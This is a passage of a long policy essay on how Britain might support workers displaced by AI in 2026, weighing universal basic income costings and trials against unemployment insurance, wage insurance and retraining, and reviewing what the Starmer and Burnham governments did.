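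Stockwood's "concessionary arrangement" for jobs that disappear describes transitional income support better than a UBI. Suppose the claims handler in Norwich earns £30,000 a year and everyone in Britain receives a UBI of £100 a week. When she loses her job, she loses her wages and still receives £5,200 a year in UBI. The colleague who kept his job and the chief executive who cut hers receive the same amount. She is better off than she would be with nothing, but most of the money goes to people who don't need transitional support.

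Transitional support would send all the money to people like her, but it is hard to decide who they are. Few employers will certify that AI caused a redundancy, and some couldn't tell. A small firm that replaces its receptionist with software after a tax rise, for example, may not know whether the software or the tax was the cause. It would also be hard to explain to a shop worker whose branch had closed why a claims handler who lost her job to software deserved more help. The obvious solution is to help everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason.

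That still leaves out people who never had the job. When an employer leaves a vacancy unfilled, no one can identify the graduate who would have got it. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that unemployment insurance usually depends on a record of previous work, which many young people lack. She thought a UBI could be a practical answer for that reason, and because nobody knew how many people would lose their jobs or how long they would be out of work. This is the best argument for paying everyone, but paying everyone is an expensive way to reach those people.

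### What a British basic income would cost

The United Kingdom had 69.6 million people in June 2026, according to the ONS's *Provisional population estimate for the UK* (2026). About 12.6 million are under 16, a figure from official projections that Sky News' *New official projections reveal year UK population will hit record 71 million* (2026) reported. That leaves about 57 million people aged 16 and over. At £100 a week, roughly the basic rate of Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age, the sums are:

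Everyone aged 16 and over: £100 × 57 million × 52 weeks = £296 billion a year

Displaced workers: £100 × 500,000 × 52 weeks = £2.6 billion a year

The UBI costs 114 times as much. If AI displaced three million people at once, the number in PoliticsHome's worst case, paying them all £100 a week for a year would cost £15.6 billion, about a twentieth of the cost of the UBI. A government could therefore afford to pay displaced workers much more than £100 a week.

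The £296 billion is a gross cost, and supporters of a UBI rightly object when critics cite only that figure. Frayne and Goodman's *A beginner's guide to basic income costings* explains that the net cost subtracts the benefits a UBI replaces and the extra tax it brings in. The net cost is zero if a pensioner receives £100 a week in UBI and £100 a week less in state pension, or if a worker receives £5,200 in UBI and pays £5,200 more in tax.

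Their main example is a "starter" scheme by Stewart Lansley and Howard Reed, modelled in 2022. It would pay £63 a week to adults, £41 to children and £190 to people over 65. It would abolish the state pension and child benefit but mostly keep Universal Credit and disability benefits. The Big Issue magazine put the gross cost at £274 billion. The net cost would be nil because taxes would rise to cover it. People would start paying income tax at £750 a year instead of £12,570, income tax rates would rise by 3p in the pound, and workers would pay national insurance on all their earnings. According to the model, child poverty would fall from 27.3% to 12.5%.

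"Cost-neutral" describes the government's finances, but many households would notice a large change. On £30,000 a year, the claims handler would receive £3,276 and pay £3,242 more in income tax. After the extra national insurance, she would be more than £1,000 a year worse off while she was working. If she lost her job, the extra tax would stop and the payment would continue, so the scheme would give her some insurance, though at a fairly high price for £63 a week.

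Published costings differ enormously, mainly because they assume different payments and count different things:

| Costing | Payment to each adult | Gross cost a year | Net cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | about £400 a month, working age only | over £200bn | no figure |
| Lansley and Reed, starter scheme | £63 a week, more for over-65s | £274bn | nil, after tax rises |
| Widerquist and Arndt | £8,040 a year | no figure | about £45bn |
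| Bourne | £19,200 a year | about £1 trillion | £600bn |

The first estimate comes from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS). *The economics of a Universal Basic Income* (2025) points out that the sum exceeds the National Health Service budget, and says a large bill would remain even if the government scrapped every means-tested benefit.

*The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom* (Widerquist and Arndt, 2023) gives a far lower figure for a larger payment because it counts only the money that moves from net contributors to net recipients. For example, an adult who earns £10,000, pays half of it in tax and receives £8,040 is £3,040 ahead, so only £3,040 counts. About 54% of families would gain. The net figure is a sensible measure of how much income is redistributed, but the government would still have to collect and pay out a much larger sum. The calculation also uses data from 2019–20,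 and prices have risen a great deal since.

The highest estimate comes from *UBI*, a comment that Bourne, a critic of basic income, wrote for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. His figure of £19,200 a year equals the £1,600 a month that researchers had suggested for a small trial. Frayne and Goodman complain that opponents use that figure as if someone had proposed it for the whole country. But the figure is closer to what people need to live on, and Lansley and Reed's own most generous scheme would cost £677 billion gross.

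Some supporters argue that a UBI would partly pay for itself. Tax Research UK's *UBI and the Common Sense Policy Group* (January 2026) presented findings from a group that includes Reed that public spending stimulates the economy more than the Treasury assumes. Extra spending has this effect when businesses have idle staff and few orders. But a cost-neutral UBI also raises taxes, and the people paying them will spend less, so the net boost is likely to be much smaller.

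Growth from AI could not easily cover the cost either. At the top of the OECD range, AI would raise output by about 14% after ten years, or roughly £420 billion in today's economy. At its usual share, the Treasury would collect about £150 billion of that. Even if the government spent all of that revenue on the UBI, and none on hospitals, defence or debt, it would cover only half the gross cost of paying everyone £100 a week.

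### Trials in Finland, America and Wales

Trials could show whether people stop working when they receive money with no conditions. Three of them bear most directly on displaced workers in Britain:

| Trial | Payment | Recipients | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month | 2,000 unemployed people | two years | about six more days of work in a year |
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month | 1,000 people on low incomes | three years | 2 percentage points less likely to work; about 1.3 fewer hours a week |
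| Wales, from 2022 | £1,600 a month before tax | more than 600 young people leaving care | two years | not the main outcome studied |

The Finnish government chose its recipients at random from people on unemployment benefit. They did not have to look for a job, and they could keep the money if they found one. Researchers compared them with people on ordinary benefits and found the small increase in work during the second year. However, the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for people on ordinary benefits, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the basic income. The recipients also reported better wellbeing.

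OpenResearch is an American research organisation that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, helped to fund. *From innovation to inequality* (White, 2025) cites its study as a prime example of AI leaders' interest in a UBI. The study gave one group $1,000 a month and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Recipients of the $1,000 spent more on basic needs and on helping others, and most of those with jobs kept working. Their hours fell modestly on average. Finland's result doesn't offset that fall, because most of the Americans were already in work and the Finns were not.

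The Welsh trial paid much more, but to 18-year-olds, many of whom might sensibly use the money to stay in education. Its evaluators have focused on housing, education and mental health, according to HRreview.

None of these trials took place in a labour market that was short of jobs. A recipient in Texas who wanted work could apply to employers who were still hiring people. If AI had taken over most office work, she might search for a year and find nothing, with or without $1,000 a month. The trials were also too small to affect wages or prices, and they were funded from outside, so nobody in the study paid higher taxes to fund the payments. Bourne adds that two years of payments are not the same as an income for life. With a lifetime guarantee, someone might leave a career that they would have good reason to keep if the payments stopped after two years.

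### Would people stop working?

The IFS thought a UBI might weaken the incentive to work in two ways. Universal Credit requires many people without jobs to look for one, and a UBI would not. The taxes needed to fund a UBI would also reduce what people kept from each extra pound they earned.

The existing system has a similar problem. Above a threshold, Universal Credit claimants lose 55p of benefit for each extra £1 they earn. The IFS's *Universal credit review* (2026) found that many lose 64p once help with council tax is included, and some lose more than £1. A UBI is not withdrawn when someone takes a job, but Widerquist and Arndt's scheme would tax everyone who gained from it at 50%, a rate only slightly below Universal Credit's 55% that would apply to far more people.

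A basic income's effect on the incentive to work matters more when employers have jobs to fill. If a paralegal stops applying for a post that a hundred others want, one of them gets it and the economy loses very little. It loses more if people stop looking for work while care homes and building firms can't find staff. British employers still had 690,000 vacancies in the autumn of 2026, so the objection about incentives is stronger now than it would be after the mass unemployment that UBI supporters fear.

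In the Financial Times' *UBI fans must remember a job is about more than the money*, a columnist replied to Stockwood that work also gives people company, routine and a sense of purpose, which a cash payment can't replace. He wanted the state to protect the possibility of having a job, rather than any particular job, and said that if it ever came to a choice between that possibility and AI, "we should switch off the machine".

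A UBI doesn't stop anyone from working, and refusing the claims handler a payment won't restore her routine. The columnist's point is stronger as advice about where to spend limited money. He favoured topping up low wages and subsidising jobs for people starting their careers. An American bill announced in September follows a similar principle. It would tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small units of text their systems process, and use the money to fund jobs if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

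A flat payment can also be unfair to people with greater needs. Disabled people currently receive more than others, and the IFS warned that a UBI would require making their support much less generous. Lansley and Reed avoid this by keeping disability benefits, but the system loses much of the simplicity that makes a UBI attractive. Targeted payments can also do more for the same money. The Economics Observatory, where economists explain research to the public, estimated that a UBI at current benefit levels would lift 90,000 Scottish children out of poverty. Raising benefits for poor families and removing limits on those benefits would lift out 100,000, for £1 billion a year.

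Supporters reply that companies that replace their workers may have too few customers. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, an article for a network of basic income advocates, quotes the futurist Martin Ford's view that the economy will need another way to put money in consumers' hands if jobs no longer do so. But payments only to displaced workers would also do this, and probably more effectively per pound, because people who have just lost their wages are likely to spend most of what they receive. Ford's argument favours a UBI over targeted payments only when so many people have lost their incomes that there is little point in identifying those who haven't.

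Voters may need persuading as well. Nicholson notes in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse* that more than three-quarters of Swiss voters rejected a basic income in a 2016 referendum. That vote took place before ChatGPT existed, so it is a weak guide to what people would choose if AI had taken a large share of their jobs.

### Would AI's winners pay?

Share Radio (2026), a British financial broadcaster, called Stockwood's levy illogical because most technology companies create their wealth outside the country. Britain imposed a windfall tax on oil and gas companies in 2022, but those companies can't move North Sea fields abroad. It is also hard to know whom to tax. *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI*, an article on the discussion website Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the largest profits might go to the companies that own the chips or, if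 AI becomes a cheap commodity, to those that own valuable data.

Britain can get round part of the problem by taxing companies' sales in the country instead of the profits they declare there. It already had a 2% digital services tax on search engines, social media and online marketplaces, which raised about £800 million in 2024–25. That would pay £100 a week for a year to about 150,000 displaced workers. Shared among the 57 million people aged 16 and over, it would come to £14 each a year.

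A wealth tax would raise more. Campaigners estimate that a 2% annual tax on wealth above £10 million would bring in £24 billion, according to Tax Policy Associates (2025), a think tank that studies tax policy. That could fund £100 a week for 4.6 million people, or £8 a week for everyone. The tax could bring in less than that if rich people left the country. Fortune reported that the number of British millionaires had fallen to its lowest level in nearly two decades, and that many people blamed high taxes and inflation. Others are willing to pay. The broadcaster Gary Lineker and the actor Simon Pegg are among 120 millionaires who signed a letter asking the British government to tax them more (Burleigh, 2026). Because the signatories volunteered, their willingness to pay is weak evidence of how other millionaires would respond.

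Marinescu feared that the people who gained from AI would later ask, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" She also noted that nobody yet knew who would win and who would lose. That uncertainty is a good reason to legislate early, since people are more willing to share a risk before they know whom it will hurt. She thought another advantage of taxing AI was that it would slow adoption and give workers more time to find other jobs. Kendall wanted faster adoption, so for her the delay would have been a drawback.

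Some of those likely to profit from AI have supported higher taxes in principle. In June 2026 Amodei called on governments to tax AI companies, or to raise taxes on capital gains, to fund a UBI if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*. OpenAI had proposed taxes on automated labour and a public wealth fund in April. Altman now prefers "universal basic compute", a share of AI's productive power instead of cash, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Jeff Bezos was less keen, saying that doubling his taxes would not help a teacher in Queens.

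Even if sincere, these offers would do little for workers in Norwich. OpenAI's fund would pay its returns to American citizens (Fortune, 2026). British workers would depend on a British tax or fund, such as the national AI dividend fund that the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed in August. Parliament can tax the companies without their consent, but it needs them to keep selling and investing in Britain on terms that leave something to tax.

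### Insurance, wage top-ups and retraining

Britain could help displaced workers without a UBI. *UBI-eh?*, a University of Bath report by Chrisp, Pearce and colleagues, examined a series of smaller social security reforms as an alternative. For people who lose their jobs, the main options are unemployment insurance, wage insurance and retraining grants.

Britain's existing unemployment insurance is meagre. A worker who has paid enough national insurance can claim a little over £90 a week for up to six months, regardless of previous earnings. The claims handler was earning £577 a week. Denmark pays members of its unemployment insurance funds up to 90% of their previous wages for as long as two years, though a cap means well-paid staff get a much smaller share. If Britain paid 60% for one year, she would receive £18,000, and 500,000 people like her would cost £9 billion. She would not have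 to prove that AI had caused her job loss. But some people would look for work less urgently while the payments lasted, and the payments would end after a year even if her occupation never recovered.

Wage insurance helps people who find a new job that pays less. If someone went from a £30,000 job to one at £24,000, a scheme covering half the difference would pay them £3,000 a year. The United States has tried this for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade, paying half the gap up to $10,000 over two years. It was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Dimon had criticised, but this part seems to have worked rather well. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that workers who qualified returned to employment sooner and earned more over the following years. Wage insurance suits Dimon's truck driver, who can find work only at a fraction of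 his old pay, but it doesn't help people who can't find a job.

Retraining was the other half of Stockwood's proposal, and Starmer had preferred it to a UBI before taking office, according to HRreview. A grant of £5,000 for each of 500,000 people would cost £2.5 billion. American trials have had good results when courses prepared carefully selected applicants for jobs that local employers were trying to fill. AI makes it hard to predict which jobs those will be in three years. Someone who followed what was then excellent advice and retrained as a programmer in 2021 would have entered the job market shortly before employment among young programmers fell sharply. Courses also take months, and students still have to pay rent, so a grant without income support mostly helps people with savings or a working partner.

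A year of insurance and a training grant would together cost about £11.5 billion for 500,000 people, around 4% of the gross cost of the UBI, and would give the claims handler more than four times as much as the UBI in her first year. They would do much less for a 22-year-old whose trainee post was never created. She has no previous wage to insure and has not been made redundant, so she would need a separate offer, such as a training place with a living allowance or a subsidised first job.

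## What the Starmer government did for displaced workers

Blackhurst ended his January column by telling Starmer that Britain needed "a policy for the downside". By the time Starmer left office on 20 July, his government had set up bodies to study AI's effect on jobs and was funding a lot of training, mostly for young people. It had not introduced any payment for people who lost their jobs to AI.

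When anyone asked what they were doing about AI and jobs, ministers usually mentioned some of these six measures:

| Measure | Type | Money | Began | Meant for | Progress by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and the Future of Work Unit | monitoring | no figure | January 2026 | ministers and officials | one assessment |
| AI Economics Institute | monitoring | no figure | June 2026 | ministers and officials | chair appointed, data agreements made |
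| Early Careers Jobs Alliance | monitoring and advice | £20m | June 2026 | employers and new recruits | first report due in autumn |
| AI Skills Boost | training | no figure | June 2025 | any adult | 1.7 million people "reached" |
| TechFirst | training | £187m | June 2025 | mainly school pupils | 5 of 12 regional partners confirmed |
| Youth guarantee | training and temporary jobs | £1.5bn, later £2.5bn, including apprenticeships | jobs offer announced September 2025 | people aged 16 to 24 | wider jobs offer due in autumn |

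None of the six is income support. The closest is the youth guarantee's temporary job, which pays a wage but only to people under 25.

### Monitoring the labour market

Kendall launched the AI and the Future of Work Unit on 28 January, the day of her Bloomberg speech. Its job was to monitor AI's effects and advise "on when new policies should be implemented", according to DSIT's announcement, *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) had recommended such a unit a year earlier. Outside experts advising the unit included the economists Diane Coyle and Daniel Susskind, Naomi Weir of the CBI, and Mike Clancy, who leads the trade union Prospect.

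The unit's January assessment could not establish whether AI was causing the fall in hiring. In February an MP asked how DSIT would track AI's effects on different regions, industries and income groups. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister there, cited the assessment as an example of the unit's work but did not say how DSIT would track any of these effects.

The chancellor announced a larger body, the AI Economics Institute, in a speech at a London business school on 17 March (Reeves, 2026, *Mais Lecture 2026*). The institute, a joint body of the Treasury and DSIT, opened on 8 June and absorbed the unit, which was then little more than four months old. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. More than 20 companies, including BT and the energy supplier EDF, agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, according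 to the government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed to collaborate.

The institute should give ministers much better evidence than they had in January. It planned to explore what data it could use from HMRC, the tax authority, whose records might let economists follow the pay of people whose employers adopted AI, much as the Danish researchers did. The company data will need more care because the companies volunteered, so those making the deepest cuts may be missing, and because the four AI companies have a commercial interest in the results.

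The government described the institute as "not a policy-setting body". If the institute's economists found that insurers were replacing claims handlers, a department such as DWP would still have to decide what to do for those workers.

### Short courses for ten million workers

AI Skills Boost began in June 2025 as a partnership with 11 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to train 7.5 million workers. In January the government raised the target to 10 million by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce. Any adult in the UK can take part. The courses teach people to use simple AI tools to draft text, create content and do administrative work. Some last less than 20 minutes, and anyone who completes an approved course receives a virtual badge.

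By January the partners had delivered a million courses, by their own count, though one person could account for several of them. On 13 July the minister answering questions in the House of Lords said that the programme had "already reached 1.7 million" people, an average of about 130,000 a month since it began. Reaching 10 million by the end of 2030 would take about 155,000 a month, roughly a fifth more.

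In the same exchange, a peer said that most courses on the programme's website reportedly charged fees and that some were tied to particular products. The minister promised to look at their quality but did not address the fees. The government's promise of free training may still be accurate, because the website lists many courses besides the approved introductory ones. Another peer complained that the minister had made clear what the government's programmes cost but not how well they worked. The minister replied that TechFirst was producing "good outcomes" but gave no figures.

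A short course may well help people who still have a job to do it faster. It offers much less to the claims handler in Norwich once her employer has replaced her. She needs a different job, and a badge held by ten million people won't make her stand out. Some displaced workers already have far more advanced AI skills than these courses teach. On 4 June the Bishop of Hereford told the Lords that his son's partner had recently lost her job because of an AI system she had developed herself (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Hereford asks about impact of AI on jobs*, 2026).

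Euan Blair, who runs Multiverse, a training company and one of the programme's partners, called AI training "the best possible insurance policy against the changes automation will bring". Unlike insurance, which normally pays out after a loss, the courses don't replace any of a displaced worker's lost wages.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, thought the programme was too small. On 13 April he quoted research by the polling company Ipsos, which the government had also cited, showing that 84% of workers had done no AI training in the previous 12 months. He asked for personal learning accounts, which would let people choose their own training. Lloyd replied that the programme was "extremely ambitious in its reach" but did not respond to the request for accounts. The 84% figure shows how far the government still had to go and is a good reason to run the programme, but it doesn't measure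 whether AI training protects jobs.

Longer courses were available too. In a written answer in January (Parallel Parliament, *Employment and Training*, 2026), DWP named the Adult Skills Fund and apprenticeships as ways to retrain at any stage of life. In March, the government started an 18-month apprenticeship in AI and automation, which is a much more serious preparation for a new job than a 20-minute course.

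But the government was also moving apprenticeship money towards younger people. The apprenticeships it was "streamlining" included those for team leaders and operations managers, which tend to suit people in mid-career. Lord Knight, a former employment minister, had already worried that middle-aged workers who lost their jobs to technology might "lose hope that they can retrain", Vickers wrote in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?* in late 2025.

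### Help for young people

TechFirst is mainly a schools programme. It aims to reach a million young people by 2029, and its regional partners have agreed to reach about 800,000 pupils aged 11 to 18. At least half of those pupils must come from the most disadvantaged schools, according to DSIT's June announcement, *Entry-level jobs support, AI bootcamps and tech training*. If all £187 million went on the million young people, it would come to less than £190 each. Some of it goes elsewhere, including £27 million over four years for TechLocal, which pays for AI degrees and graduate traineeships and helps employers fill or create up to 1,000 technology jobs.

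TechFirst offers little to a 45-year-old who lost an office job this year, though a 12-year-old who discovers an interest in computing through it may benefit greatly in the 2030s.

The Early Careers Jobs Alliance deals more directly with the loss of junior posts that Klein Teeselink found. It brings together employers, unions and young people to study how entry-level work is changing, and to show companies how to redesign jobs without shutting out beginners. Clancy chairs it with Katie Gallagher, who runs the trade body Manchester Digital. It started with digital and technology companies, with plans to extend to seven other sectors, including finance and professional services. Employers can ignore its advice, though, and £20 million would not cover many trainees if the alliance had to pay companies to take them on.

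The announcement also included two small trials. In five areas of north-west England, teenagers at risk of leaving school without work or further study would take an AI course in the summer, and everyone who completed it would get a paid apprenticeship. A second trial, due in early 2027, would give unemployed young people in the North East at least six months of work with training from companies such as Sage and Microsoft.

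Unions wanted the government to do more. The TUC, the federation to which most British unions belong, called the June measures "tentative first steps", the left-wing daily Morning Star's *Labour’s AI support package lacks ‘concrete action,’ unions say* reported. The TUC's assistant general secretary, Kate Bell, asked for seats on company boards and legal rights for workers to decide how employers introduce AI. These rights might prevent some redundancies, which none of the government's six measures would do directly.

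The youth guarantee involved far more money, though ministers described the sum confusingly. Lloyd spoke in April of a "£1.5 billion youth guarantee", but that amount appears to include extra money for apprenticeships. The June announcement put the guarantee alone at £820 million. The government had added £1 billion in March, bringing the total for the guarantee and apprenticeships to £2.5 billion over three years, according to its press release *Major employment drive to help unlock 200,000 new jobs and apprenticeships*.

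This money was meant to provide about 500,000 opportunities, of which 295,000 were work experience or short training placements. The rest were jobs and apprenticeships, including 90,000 temporary jobs for which the government would pay the whole wage.

Suppose a 22-year-old finished university in July 2026, found that employers had stopped recruiting trainees, and claimed Universal Credit at once. If she was still looking for work after six months, a business that hired her could receive £3,000. After 18 months, in January 2028, she could take one of the temporary jobs, which offer 25 hours a week at the minimum wage for six months. The government did not plan to open these jobs to people aged 22 to 24 until autumn 2026, so nobody could judge the results for her age group when Starmer left.

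She would not have to prove that AI was the reason she was out of work. But 18 months is a long time to wait, and the work might not lead to a lasting job. Carsten Jung of the think tank IPPR asked in Vickers's article whether the jobs would be in "future-proofed industries". The government was extending its foundation apprenticeships, which are for people aged 16 to 21, to hospitality and retail, two industries that had been cutting jobs.

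### What a displaced worker could claim

Kendall said in June that she wanted workers to be "supported through the jobs transition – not left to cope on their own". If the claims handler had lost her £30,000 job in July, the state would have offered her existing benefits, on top of any redundancy pay from her employer.

Britain's existing unemployment insurance, new style jobseeker's allowance, paid up to £95.55 a week, or £75.65 to people under 25, according to Citizens Advice's *Check if you can get new style JSA*. Over the full six months she could have received just under £2,500, about a sixth of her old wage. Universal Credit might have helped with her rent if she had little savings and no partner with a good income.

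In 2023, the think tank Resolution Foundation's *From safety net to springboard* found that an unemployed single person without children who had earned the average wage could expect about 40% of their previous income, including help with housing. Britain had the third-lowest unemployment benefit among OECD countries, according to Vickers. Jung added that people who resigned to retrain would "lose all" their income. The system therefore discouraged workers from preparing before their jobs disappeared, even though ministers wanted them to.

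A law passed in 2025 raises the basic amount of Universal Credit faster than prices for four years from April 2026, according to *Welfare reform*, a guide from the Child Poverty Action Group. The rise helps displaced workers who qualify, though it had nothing to do with AI.

The government also planned a new benefit, unemployment insurance, to replace jobseeker's allowance and a sickness benefit that most recipients can claim indefinitely. At 2025 rates it would pay £140.55 a week instead of £92.05, regardless of savings or a partner's income. The government suggested that payments might last 6 to 12 months. IFS's *Government’s proposed unemployment insurance benefit could save billions* (2025) explains that the reform could reduce public spending overall because the new payments would stop after a fixed time.

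This was the closest the government came to a plan for transitional income support, and it would have paid the claims handler about a quarter of her old wage. A consultation on the proposal ended in June 2025, and that October the government promised details "in due course". CPAG estimates that it will start in 2028–29. Ministers could have presented it as help for people displaced by AI, or tried to bring it forward, but they didn't mention it in their replies to Parliament about AI and jobs.

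DWP also stood by its July 2025 answer that it was not considering UBI as a replacement for the benefits system. McGovern had given the same reply to questions about trials in Britain and trials abroad. Two weeks later an MP asked what lessons she had learnt from the foreign trials. Parallel Parliament's *Employment and Poverty* (2025) shows that on 17 July she referred the MP to her earlier answer, which contained no lessons. That appears to have been DWP's last published answer on UBI before Starmer left.

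### What ministers told Parliament

Members of both Houses repeatedly asked what would happen if AI destroyed many jobs. In October 2025 an MP asked DWP to assess how such losses would affect "the level of unemployment benefit". Diana Johnson, the employment minister, replied that the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits had fallen by 73,000 in a year, to 1.69 million, according to Parallel Parliament's *Unemployment* (2025). She added that DWP had "a strong track record of providing financial help during economic shifts". She gave no assessment and did not say whether benefits would be high enough.

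On 25 February Lord Pitkeathley, a Labour peer, said the government did not seem to have tested "a scenario in which AI-driven displacement materially outpaces job creation". He mentioned a net job loss of about 8%, which seems to have been Morgan Stanley's figure and does not apply to the whole country, but his request for such a test was still sensible. It could show how many people would need benefits if, say, a million jobs disappeared in two years, and whether job centres could cope.

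Lord Leong, replying for the government, had opened by saying it was "planning for all possible outcomes", according to Hansard. If so, it should already have had a plan for the outcome that worried Lord Pitkeathley. Leong did not agree to a test and instead talked about training and the unit. When another Labour peer, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, pressed him about graduates, Leong conceded that AI would replace some work, then talked about training again.

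Lord Pitkeathley may have got some of what he wanted in June, when the government tasked the AI Economics Institute with modelling different futures and testing its assumptions. The institute had been open for only six weeks when Starmer left.

The written question of 3 March was the most direct. It covered the government's assessment of displacement by AI, its consideration of "transitional income support or retraining mechanisms", and the effect of those measures on productivity and the public finances. Lloyd cited the January assessment on the first point and described AI Skills Boost on the second, which counts as an answer because the question allowed for either income support or retraining. She did not mention income support or estimate the cost of any of the measures.

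Over several months, MPs and peers asked about job losses, benefits and income support, and ministers kept pointing to monitoring and training. Ministers often avoid awkward questions, and it would be unfair to expect them to announce a new benefit in a written answer, but these were obvious opportunities to mention any plan for supporting incomes.

### The case for waiting

The government's defence was that nobody knew how large the change would be and that it was preparing for a range of outcomes. Narayan said so on 12 January, before Stockwood's interview, and Lloyd repeated it a month later.

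The defence was reasonable up to a point. The evidence had not shown that AI was reducing total employment, and unemployment fell during 2026. A permanent new benefit might have cost billions to deal with losses that never came. People who lost their jobs to AI could already claim the same benefits as anyone else, however low those were. Research also suggested that AI was affecting junior posts most, so it made sense to concentrate on young people.

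Uncertainty is also the usual reason for buying insurance. The Resolution Foundation estimated that paying 65% of previous wages for up to three months, with a cap, would cost about £0.4 billion a year. The cost would rise if AI put many more people out of work, but so would the need. The government had accepted all of Clifford's recommendations on AI investment and adoption despite the uncertainty.

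Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because benefits take years to change. The government published its plan for unemployment insurance in spring 2025 and might not pay anyone until 2028–29. If the institute's economists found large job losses in 2027 and ministers began designing a new payment then, the first payments would come in about 2030 on a similar timetable, when some of the people who needed them would have been out of work for three years.

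Ministers may have prepared more than they admitted. A Whitehall source told Vickers in late 2025 that the government had commissioned several pieces of research on AI and jobs, "none of it for external consumption". Parliament therefore could not check whether any worst-case plans included money for people who lost their wages. Keeping such plans private can still be sensible, since a leaked forecast of mass unemployment might frighten employers and voters.

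## What changed under Andy Burnham

When Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, Blackhurst had been waiting almost six months for "a policy for the downside". Burnham replaced most of the senior ministers who had sought AI investment and broke up the department that led on AI. By late November he was speaking about AI with much more alarm than Starmer ever had. But when MPs asked what the state was doing about job losses, his ministers gave much the same answers as Starmer's had.

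### New ministers and a broken-up department

The government's official list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), names Kendall, Reeves, Darren Jones and Stockwood among those who left. Lloyd, Leong and Narayan, who had answered many of Parliament's questions about AI and jobs, stayed in the government.

Accounts conflict on whether Stockwood's post was left vacant or merged with a post covering science and innovation. The official list, last updated on 23 July, gives nobody the title of minister for investment. However, it doesn't set out most junior ministers' duties, so someone in the business department may have taken on the work without the title.

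Downing Street confirmed the end of DSIT on Burnham's first day, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). Universities and technology organisations had criticised the idea as soon as details emerged. Two days after the confirmation, the House of Lords pressed ministers about funding and strategy for AI and science, as Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026) reported.

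DSIT's work was split between an enlarged business department, the culture department and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, warned in *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation* that the split of responsibilities was unclear. For instance, it says Burnham appointed Lord Vallance, the former science minister, to chair a new AI Taskforce, while DWP says the AI minister leads it. Both could be true, but an outsider would struggle to know whom to ask.

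The AI minister is Kanishka Narayan, who works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department and attends cabinet. The main changes were:

| Task | Before 20 July | By the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | DSIT, under Kendall | Narayan, the AI Taskforce and a new cabinet committee |
| Attracting investors | Stockwood | no minister for investment on the July list |
| Research on AI and jobs | AI Economics Institute | AI Economics Institute, with £23m more |
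| Benefits and job centres | DWP, under Pat McFadden | DWP, under Pat McFadden |

The last two rows matter most for displaced workers and show the least change. DSIT had never run benefits, so its disappearance did not reduce payments to people who had lost their jobs. DWP kept six of its seven ministers, which the Institute for Government took as a sign that Burnham wanted McFadden to continue his work on welfare. The AI Economics Institute had absorbed the Future of Work Unit in June, and it remained in place after the loss of DSIT, one of its two parent departments.

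### What DWP told MPs

In late August, Afzal Khan, a Labour MP, asked DWP what it was doing to reduce the risk of AI displacing workers. Andrew Western, a minister there, replied on 8 September. Almost all the measures he listed were inherited from Starmer: the institute, AI Skills Boost, TechFirst, apprenticeships and subsidised placements for young people. He said the institute's research would allow the government to "respond to labour market shocks", but did not say what the response might be.

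Another Labour MP, Catherine Fookes, asked in November how DWP was monitoring AI's effects on graduate and entry-level jobs. In his reply of 30 November, recorded in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), Western said the government was watching for "both job creation and displacement", and that the chancellor had provided the institute's extra £23 million in the Budget. He gave no figures for jobs created or displaced, and then described the training programmes.

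The extra money was useful because Britain still lacked good evidence on whether AI was causing job losses. But neither answer mentions a UBI, the planned unemployment insurance or any other payment. If the claims handler in Norwich had lost her job in November instead of July, DWP would have had nothing new to offer her.

Burnham had been in office for only four months and unemployment was falling, so his government could reasonably have put other problems first. But Khan had asked directly about reducing the harm from displacement, and the government already had a written proposal for unemployment insurance.

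### Warnings from former ministers

Two people who had recently sat in Starmer's cabinet were much less relaxed. In September Darren Jones warned that a shock to jobs could "crack" the economy and set off a "populist backlash", International Business Times UK reported. He expanded on this in his lecture of 30 November.

Jones argued that the British state depends on taxing wages and spending, so it would be in trouble if AI did people's work instead. He also feared that Britain would become "a sophisticated customer of American technology", so that other countries would tax wealth generated in Britain. Blackhurst had made nearly the same complaint in January, that Britain would keep little of the gain.

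Jones quoted estimates from the Windfall Trust that AI could affect one million to seven million British workers. Lost tax could reach £50 billion and extra welfare spending £20 billion, which together exceed the defence budget for 2025–26.

If those maximum costs correspond to the maximum number of workers, they come to about £7,100 in lost tax and £2,900 in extra benefits per person. The tax figure is plausible, since the claims handler and her employer together pay about £8,600 a year in income tax and national insurance on a £30,000 salary. The benefits figure is low, only slightly more than she could get from six months of jobseeker's allowance. The estimate therefore seems to be based on many of those affected keeping some work or finding more, or on Britain continuing to pay the unemployed very little.

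More generous support would be hard to afford for seven million people. Unemployment insurance paying 60% of a £30,000 salary would cost £126 billion a year, just as tax revenue was falling. But seven million is more than a fifth of British employees, and official figures showed no sign of losses of that size. Insuring one million people at the same rate would cost £18 billion a year, which would be painful but possible.

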